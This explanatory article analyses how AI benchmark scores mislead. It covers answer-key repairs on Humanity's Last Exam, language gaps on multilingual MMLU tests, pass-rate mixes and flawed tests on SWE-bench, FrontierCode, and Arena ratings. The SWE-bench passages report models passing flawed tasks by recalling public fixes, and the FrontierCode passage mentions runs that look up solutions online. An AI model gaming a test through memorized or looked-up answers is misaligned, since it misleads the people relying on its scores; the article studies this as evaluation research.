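*HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), checked all of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so the change in scores better shows how much the errors mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the full text-only exam and 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its whole gain came from those questions,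 they made up about 26% of the exam. Most of the other models' results imply a similar share.

After the repairs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.9% on the changed questions and 48.2% on the whole exam, so the changed questions now look about as hard as the rest. But the researchers used AI models to help find and check errors, which may have biased some new answers towards those that models tend to produce.

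The exam's average also depends heavily on mathematics. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that mathematics makes up 45% of the 2,158 text-only questions, while computer science and biology with medicine make up about 10% each. MMLU gives mathematics less weight, so a model strong in mathematics could rank much higher on this exam than on MMLU. The text-only questions also cover more than 100 disciplines, with an average of about 20 questions each, which is too few for a reliable score in most of them.

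A harder exam should make subject differences easier to see, because it moves scores away from the ceiling. But the question filter for Humanity's Last Exam pushed early scores down in every subject, leaving little room for differences, and wrong answer keys then lowered scores in some subjects more than others. Zhai and colleagues found that the repaired questions in physics and in biology and medicine had particularly low scores before the repairs and gained the most from them, while those in chemistry and computer science gained less. On the repaired questions at least, errors in the exam caused part of the apparent gap between subjects, and fixing them narrowed it.

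## Language gaps behind English results

A model's score on an English knowledge exam such as MMLU is a poor guide to how it handles the same questions in another language. In tests that Anthropic ran and reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro both scored 93.1% on MMLU in English. In Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 82.4% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.2%.

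Many headline scores leave out languages other than English. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company's Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text and excludes multilingual performance, which the company tests separately. A model could therefore get much worse at Swahili and keep the same index score. English results on safety tests may not carry over to other languages either.

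Averaging over many languages solves only part of the problem. If one of 42 languages scores 20 points below the others, the average drops by less than half a point.

### The same questions in every language

A parallel test asks the same questions in each language, so a model's lower score in one language can't be due to a different mix of subjects, as it could be if each language had its own exam.

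The best-known parallel tests come from the MMLU family. For MMMLU, OpenAI had professional translators put the exam into 14 languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers 42 languages including English. Professionals worked on 14 of its translations, volunteers and other contributors worked on 11, and the other 16 are machine translations. MMLU-ProX extends the harder MMLU-Pro to 29 languages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) reports that each language version has 11,829 questions with up to ten answer options, and that a shorter edition has 658. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 658 questions is about 1.6 points, so the shorter edition can detect only fairly large gaps.

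### How far the weakest languages lag

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists MMMLU scores for the two open-weight models in its title and three other OpenAI models. The English scores for those three come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test results. All figures below are for the high reasoning setting.

| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba | Average of 14 languages | English minus Yoruba |
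|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 23.2 points |
| o4-mini | 90.3% | 88.0% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 85.2% | 19.5 points |
| o3 | 93.3% | 91.1% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 15.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 81.2% | 60.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% | 35.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.0% | 85.9% | 72.3% | 62.4% | 81.3% | 27.6 points |

Every model scored lowest in Yoruba out of the 14 languages. The larger gpt-oss model beat o3-mini by 3.1 points in English and by 0.6 on the average, but trailed it in Swahili and Yoruba. Someone building a service for Yoruba speakers would pick the worse of the two if they relied on either the English score or the average.

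The gap also depends on how long a model reasons before it answers. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high improved its score by 4.1 points in English and 12.7 in Yoruba.

Anthropic's card reports Global-MMLU results for a later group of models. It sorts the languages other than English by how much digital text they have, into high-resource (such as French), mid-resource (such as Hindi) and low-resource (such as Igbo) languages.

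| | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.1% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.0% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| 12 low-resource languages | 81.3% | 83.8% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Yoruba | 73.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
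| Igbo | 77.9% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 85.3% | 88.1% |
| **All 42 languages** | **87.9%** | **88.7%** | **90.1%** | **90.1%** | **91.8%** |
| English minus lowest language | 19.9 points | 16.2 points | 13.2 points | 10.7 points | 8.2 points |

Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average than Sonnet 4.5 and scored 7.1 points higher in Yoruba, but it scored 1.2 points lower in Igbo. The gain in the average may not reflect a better model, because Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting and gave Sonnet 4.5 only a small reasoning allowance. With reasoning switched off, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower.

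Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% over the 42 languages, compared with 93.6% for Fable 5, but no per-language scores. The 0.4-point rise could hide a drop of several points in one or two languages.

### Counting languages or counting speakers

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro tie at 90.1%, but the tie depends on counting every language equally. Opus leads by 0.7 or 0.8 points in English and in the high- and mid-resource groups, while GPT-5.2 Pro leads by 1.7 points in the low-resource group. These leads cancel out when the low-resource group has about 29% of the weight, and it has 28.6% here because it contains 12 of the 42 languages.

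An average can instead weight each language by its number of speakers. Rough estimates that include second-language speakers are 1.5 billion people for English (21% of the weight), 3.5 billion for the high-resource languages (50%), 1.6 billion for the mid-resource ones (23%) and 0.45 billion for the low-resource ones (6%).

| Weighting | Share of low-resource languages | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
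| Every language equal | 28.6% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| By number of speakers | 6% | **92.0%** | 91.4% |
| Only Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, equally | 100% | 82.4% | **84.8%** |

Opus leads when languages are weighted by number of speakers, but GPT-5.2 Pro leads for a service in three of Nigeria's main languages. The speaker totals are approximate and count bilingual people twice, and the calculation assigns each language its group's average score. Even so, Opus would stay ahead if the low-resource languages had twice as many speakers, because their share would still be far below the 29% needed to erase its lead. The leads are less certain because Anthropic ran Opus at its maximum setting and GPT-5.2 Pro at medium effort, which could matter more than a difference of 0.6 points.

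Weighting the average by number of speakers makes the weakest languages even harder to see. It raises Opus's average by 1.9 points, although the model's Igbo score is still 13 points below its English score.

### Why models do worse in some languages

Scarce training text is the most obvious cause. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites OpenAI's statement that most of GPT-4's training data was in English. It also reports a correlation between the number of websites in a language and how well models represented its speakers' values, at 72% for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for the newer GPT-4o. Representing values is a different task from answering exam questions, so these correlations are only indirect evidence about MMLU scores.

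The way models split text can add to the problem. Models read text as tokens, which are often whole words in English. Developers usually build the list of tokens from strings that are common in the training text, so words in a language with little text tend to break into many fragments, and the model has to combine more pieces to read the same question. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, because the languages whose words break into many fragments often have little training text, which can also lower scores.

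Some models also do worse because they reason in the language of the question. *Language Matters* (2025) tested this by supplying the opening words of a model's reasoning in either English or the question's language. On MMLU questions in Swahili, the open-weight model QwQ-32B scored 59.8% when it reasoned in English and 23.8% when it reasoned in Swahili, about the same as guessing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, also open-weight, scored 61.1% when it reasoned in English and 62.2% when it reasoned in Swahili. QwQ's 59.8% was still well below the 91.4% it scored on the English questions.

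Translation errors can create a gap between a model's scores in English and another language, even if the model knows that language perfectly. If the translation spoils 5% of the Igbo questions, such a model could score up to 5 points lower in Igbo than in English. Singh and colleagues found notable differences between results on human and machine translations, and consider human translation essential for measuring performance in low-resource languages. Translators are harder to find for those languages, so translation errors probably inflate the gap most where models are already weakest.

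Finally, a translated question can still depend on knowledge from one culture. Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and had at least three people label each one. They called a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators thought that answering it took knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By this definition, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, including 68% of those in the humanities and about 3% of those in science and mathematics. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

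Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models separately on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions and compared each ranking with the one from the whole sample. In an average language, the neutral questions changed 3.4 ranks and the sensitive ones changed 5.7. This gap overstates the effect of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the overall one, and about 790 sensitive questions give a noisier ranking than about 2,060 neutral ones. Science and mathematics also make up 45% of the neutral questions but only 3% of the sensitive ones, so a model that is strong in science could rank higher on the neutral questions and lower on the sensitive ones.

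### Exams written in each language

Translating an American exam into Yoruba doesn't test what a Yoruba speaker is likely to ask about. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) instead collects questions from academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The two tests have different questions and slightly different languages, so the 2.7-point gap doesn't measure missing local knowledge. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 doesn't report an INCLUDE score.

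A low score on a native exam could mean poor command of the language or ignorance of the place. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by gathering more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translate each one into English. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by how closely the answer is tied to a place. The table shows results for the best model in the study and a small open-weight one.

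| Kind of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash, original language | Gemini 3.5 Flash, English | Llama 3.1 8B, original language | Llama 3.1 8B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as physical laws | 81.1% | 75.5% | 37.5% | 53.8% |
| Answer varies by country, such as speed limits | 77.7% | 69.7% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Well-documented regional facts, such as major historical events | 86.4% | 81.7% | 38.4% | 57.6% |
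| Local knowledge, such as folk practices | 75.2% | 63.3% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| **All questions** | **79.7%** | **71.2%** | **34.7%** | **47.0%** |

Llama's main problem is language, since translating the questions into English raises its score by 16 points even when the answer is the same everywhere. Gemini does better in the original language, by 11.9 points on local knowledge and 5.6 points on questions with the same answer everywhere. Part of this advantage probably comes from faulty translations, because a physics question should be no harder in English and nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations. The larger advantage on local knowledge suggests that models recall some local facts more easily in the local language, though local terms are also harder to translate.

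All four commercial models did worse on local knowledge than on well-documented regional facts, by 14.5 points on average. The boundary between the two kinds is a little uncertain, since human labels matched GPT-5.5's on 76% of a sample of the questions. On 13.6% of the questions about regional facts and local knowledge, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys.

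Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score across all 91 languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of them. Only 8 of those 36 differences were statistically significant, so in most languages Gemini 3.5 Flash was either the best model or hard to distinguish from it. A score for a single language is also an average over places. For example, asking in Spanish instead of English helped models more on questions from Cuba and Bolivia than on questions from Panama and Uruguay.

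### Are the gaps closing?

One objection is that language gaps are temporary because each generation of models narrows them. Progress has been fast. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 51.1% on a Yoruba version of the benchmark TruthfulQA, up from 28.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each current Claude model's score as a percentage of its own English score. An earlier version of the page gives the figures for older models.

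| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 94.6% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

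The older models were tested on MMMLU and the newer ones on Global-MMLU at their maximum reasoning setting, so changes in the test and settings may account for some of the rise. Anthropic also leaves out questions that a model didn't answer or that safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for any score, which is about as large as Fable 5.2's remaining 1.5% shortfall in Yoruba. But neither factor could explain a jump from 46% to 87% in Anthropic's smallest model line.

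How much a gap has narrowed also depends on how it is measured. From o3-mini to o3, the gap between English and Yoruba scores fell from 23.2 points to 15.3. But the odds of a right answer roughly doubled in both languages, from 6.6:1 to 13.9:1 in English and from 1.8:1 to 3.5:1 in Yoruba. The English odds were 3.8 times the Yoruba odds for o3-mini and 3.9 times for o3. The gap in points shrank mainly because English was closer to the top of the scale.

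Later models have closed some of the gap. GPT-5.2 Pro's odds of answering a Global-MMLU question correctly were only 2.9 times as high in English as in Yoruba. However, its English score was almost the same as o3's, and MMLU's ceiling may have hidden further gains in English. The newest models can answer MMLU's questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but the gap might still be wide on harder questions.

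Multilingual tests saturate much as English ones do. OpenAI describes MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, as saturated for its newer models, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its MGSM leaderboard. The top models on that leaderboard were nearly tied, yet the best score in Bengali was 90.4%, so a test can stop distinguishing the best models while scores in one language still lag.

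Scores on INCLUDE-2.0 are further from the maximum, and they give less support to the idea that gaps close by themselves. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were more accurate on questions with the same answer everywhere, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that they had a smaller gap between English and the original language. The estimate leaned slightly towards a smaller gap but was too uncertain to rule out either possibility. The comparison was also between models of different sizes, and newer training methods could narrow the gap without making models larger.

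The gaps that remain are largest in cheaper models. Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, a drop nearly nine times that of the flagship, Fable 5.2. A company that relies on Fable 5.2's results but deploys Haiku 5.5 would badly underestimate how often the model fails Yoruba speakers.

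## What a pass rate on software tasks contains

Programming benchmarks usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks that a system completes. Like an average over languages, a pass rate depends on the mix of items, and in programming the important distinction is between quick repairs and longer work. Anyone can split the results of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task test of software repair, this way because programmers estimated how long each task should take.

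### How the tests grade a patch

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. The system gets the issue's text and the code as it stood before the project's developers resolved the issue. It has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

Hidden tests then decide the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch has to pass all of them, so one that fixes the bug but fails a single test gets the same score as an empty file.

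The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes. A test may therefore depend on a detail of the fix that the issue never mentions, such as the exact wording of a warning. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three programmers reviewing each task. It discarded 68.3% of the tasks for vague issues, unfair tests or other faults, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

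### Mostly short repairs

The programmers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. The task counts below come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard with 88 entries that the company last updated in September 2026. For the size of the original fixes, the source is Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share of the test | Average lines changed |
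|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 38.8% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | – |

A system could score 91% without solving one task that takes longer than an hour.

The tasks are alike in other ways too. Brand and Denain report that Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of them, and that five of the twelve projects supply more than 80%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9%, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) 4%.

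The time estimates are rough. Engineers working for METR needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four of the tasks labelled as under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the labels, but the number of lines changed rises steadily with the estimates, so they probably put the tasks in about the right order.

### Ahead overall, far behind on long tasks

On the Vals AI leaderboard, Inkling Small ranks seven places above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

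| | Inkling Small | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 80% | 77% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 43% | 76% |
| Over 4 hours | 33% | 67% |
| **All 500 tasks** | **82.2%** | **79.6%** |

The pass rates work out to 392 of the 455 tasks that take under an hour for Inkling Small, and 364 for Sonnet 5. Of the 45 longer tasks, Inkling Small solved 19 and Sonnet 5 solved 34. Inkling Small therefore solved 28 more short tasks and 15 fewer long ones, which puts it 13 tasks ahead out of 500, a lead of 2.6 points.

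Inkling Small's lead over Sonnet 5 depends on long tasks being only 9% of the test. If they made up about 16%, the two systems would tie, and if short and long tasks had equal weight, Sonnet 5 would lead by 78% to 64%. Inkling Small is still the better choice for a company that mostly needs quick bug fixes, and it also cost less in these runs, at $0.13 per task compared with $1.49 for Sonnet 5.

The gap on the long tasks is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, this pair was picked from 88 entries for its contrast, so it will look more extreme than most. Sonnet 5 is the unusual one of the two, since the six other entries that scored between 78.5% and 81% overall solved 43% to 57% of the one-to-four-hour tasks.

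The software around a model also affects the pass rate. Vals AI ran nearly all models in the same minimal program, which gives them only a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in that program and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. That difference is more than twice as large as the one between Inkling Small and Sonnet 5.

### The difference between bands shrinks

For older models, success fell steeply as tasks got longer. For the leaders of September 2026 it barely falls.

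| Model | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 1 to 4 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 26% | 58 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 74% | 19 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 98% | −1 point |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 100% | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

DeepSeek's model solved all 45 tasks that take more than an hour but failed 18 of the shorter ones. Claude Opus 5 failed the one-to-four-hour tasks about five times as often as the shortest ones, but it failed only four of the 42 one-to-four-hour tasks. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are saturated.

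At face value, the last three rows mean that several-hour repairs are now about as easy for the best systems as ten-minute ones.

### Whether the closing is real

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives good reason to doubt those rows. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, for people and models alike.

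In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to make a tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. A correct solution with any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three, so a system that repairs only the described bug fails. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

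Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. A system that passed every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, yet 17 of the 88 entries on the Vals AI leaderboard score higher. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

A model can pass such a task by remembering the fix, because the projects and their fixes are public and probably in most models' training data. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

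OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the new rule for valid usernames. GPT-5 had access to the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not given too much away. The test showed that the models remember some of the benchmark, but it did not measure how much of any score comes from memory.

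A capable system can pass some flawed tasks honestly. It might guess a function name from the project's habits, or notice the two neighbouring bugs and fix those too. OpenAI did not question any of the models that led in September, so the idea that they remembered the tasks is inferred from how similar models behaved.

The audit therefore shows that about the last 13 points of the leaders' scores can't come from fixing well-described bugs. It can't show how much of the narrowing gap between short and long tasks is real. Only 45 tasks take more than an hour, so at least 37 of the 82 flawed tasks are shorter, and both groups contain inflated results. Long tasks are probably overrepresented among the flawed ones, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. That would make the long-task scores less trustworthy than the short-task scores. The newest models may well have become much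 better at long repairs, but SWE-bench Verified can no longer confirm it.

### What maintainers would accept

Flawed tests can also favour a system by passing a patch that no project would want. In March 2026, METR measured how often this happens by asking maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

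The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect differences of taste between reviewers. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR reports 50%.

After this correction, the models' test pass rates were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

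Maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human fixes met this bar, but the models' scores were still only about half their test pass rates. The gap varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest.

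METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors revise their work after review, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on and may have recognized some of the old fixes. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's gap could be quite different.

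The study also suggests that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates. That estimate is fragile, because the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at release.

METR's maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This may not contradict OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed tasks, because OpenAI searched among tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's sample of failures was small and not random. A test that would reject some correct solutions can also reject a patch that is actually wrong.

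### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing models, released a harder successor in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as the languages of the public tasks. Scale AI chose public projects whose licences make AI developers wary of training on them, and had people rewrite unclear issues into a problem statement with a list of requirements.

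The two best models on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1%, at a time when most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. On companies' private code, GPT-5 fell to 14.9% and Opus 4.1 to 17.8%. These drops are consistent with models benefiting from having seen public code, but the private projects may simply be harder.

These averages hid uneven results. On some projects, every model failed more than 90% of the time, while on others certain models solved over half the tasks. In JavaScript and TypeScript, success rates ranged from almost zero to above 30%, depending on the model. Scale AI found that the two leading models performed more consistently across projects than the smaller models, which did moderately well on some and failed almost completely on others.

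OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and now audited it in turn. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, labelled 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers labelled 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

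The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two. Other tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* named lenient tests as the most common fault in a random sample of 100 tasks. In one of the post's examples, the tests contain a bug from the project's own history, so only an incorrect solution can pass.

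If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The top score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, so the leading system must have passed at least about 75 broken ones. On SWE-bench Verified, passing a flawed task took memory, luck or unusual foresight. On this benchmark, OpenAI's engineers judged the tests too weak on 9.4% of tasks, or about 69, so many of the passes on broken tasks could be incomplete fixes that the tests let through.

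The data company Datacurve estimated both kinds of error, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. If p is the share of tasks that a system really solves, the expected score is

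Score = 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p)

At these error rates, a system that solves 40% of the tasks would score about 36%, and one that solves 60% would score about 49%, so a 20-point difference would shrink to 13.5 points. A perfect system would score 76%. Since a real one has reached 80.3%, the rates can't hold for every system and task, and they rest on only 30 tasks judged by a language model. Datacurve also had an interest in the result, because it publishes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. According to Epoch AI, contributors wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch.

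### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the decision METR had studied, whether a maintainer would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero because the maintainer would refuse it. Any other patch is scored on the weighted share of the remaining criteria it meets, such as readable code. Language models do part of the grading.

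A working patch can score zero. One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical, but the code will go wrong if somebody later sends warnings elsewhere, and the maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejecting a patch.

In June 2026, Cognition reported the first results for the 50 hardest tasks, the 100 hardest and all 150. Because each set includes the one before it, subtracting one set's results from the next gives approximate scores for each third of the benchmark.

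| | Hardest 50 | Middle 50 | Easiest 50 | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 55% | 87% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% | 28% | 79% | 37% |

The middle columns are approximate because Cognition reports each set at the model's best reasoning setting, which may differ between sets. Even so, Opus 4.8's headline score on the same benchmark could have been 13% or 52%, depending on how many easier tasks Cognition included. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 was close behind on the easiest third but scored about half as much on the middle third.

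Version 1.1 changed how the benchmark treats cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that models may use the internet, but a run scores zero if the model looked up a source containing the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, dated 27 October 2026, which has tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code that the request doesn't mention.

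| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

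The gap between the first and last of the eight models grew from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on the new version. SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the older version and is 18.9 behind on the new one. The models looked close on version 1.1, and on the smaller tasks in that version they were. Larger tasks with less complete instructions separate them, much as the long tasks separated Inkling Small from Claude Sonnet 5.

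FrontierCode's top score of 45.5% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but SWE-bench Pro's top score was half that when it appeared. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, which protects better against memorized answers but makes the graders hard for outsiders to check. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. Cognition has also found that accepted human fixes are an unreliable standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the project's own code.

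## Overall and category ratings on chatbot leaderboards

Cognition's maintainers grade patches against written criteria, while visitors to Arena choose the better of two answers without having to say why. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. The main table published on 22 November ranks 427 models using more than 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

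### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and the platform picks two models to answer it side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena voters, lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote.

A plain win rate would be unfair, because it depends on which opponents a model happened to face. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a single strength and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes at once. On the scale that Arena publishes, where R is a model's rating,

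P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo system in chess uses the same formula but updates the ratings after every game, so the order of the games matters. The site first used Elo, then switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better estimates.

A model that leads another by 35 points is expected to win about 55 of every 100 votes between them. A lead of 100 points means 64 wins, and a lead of 400 means 91. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so a rating such as 1,527 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings.

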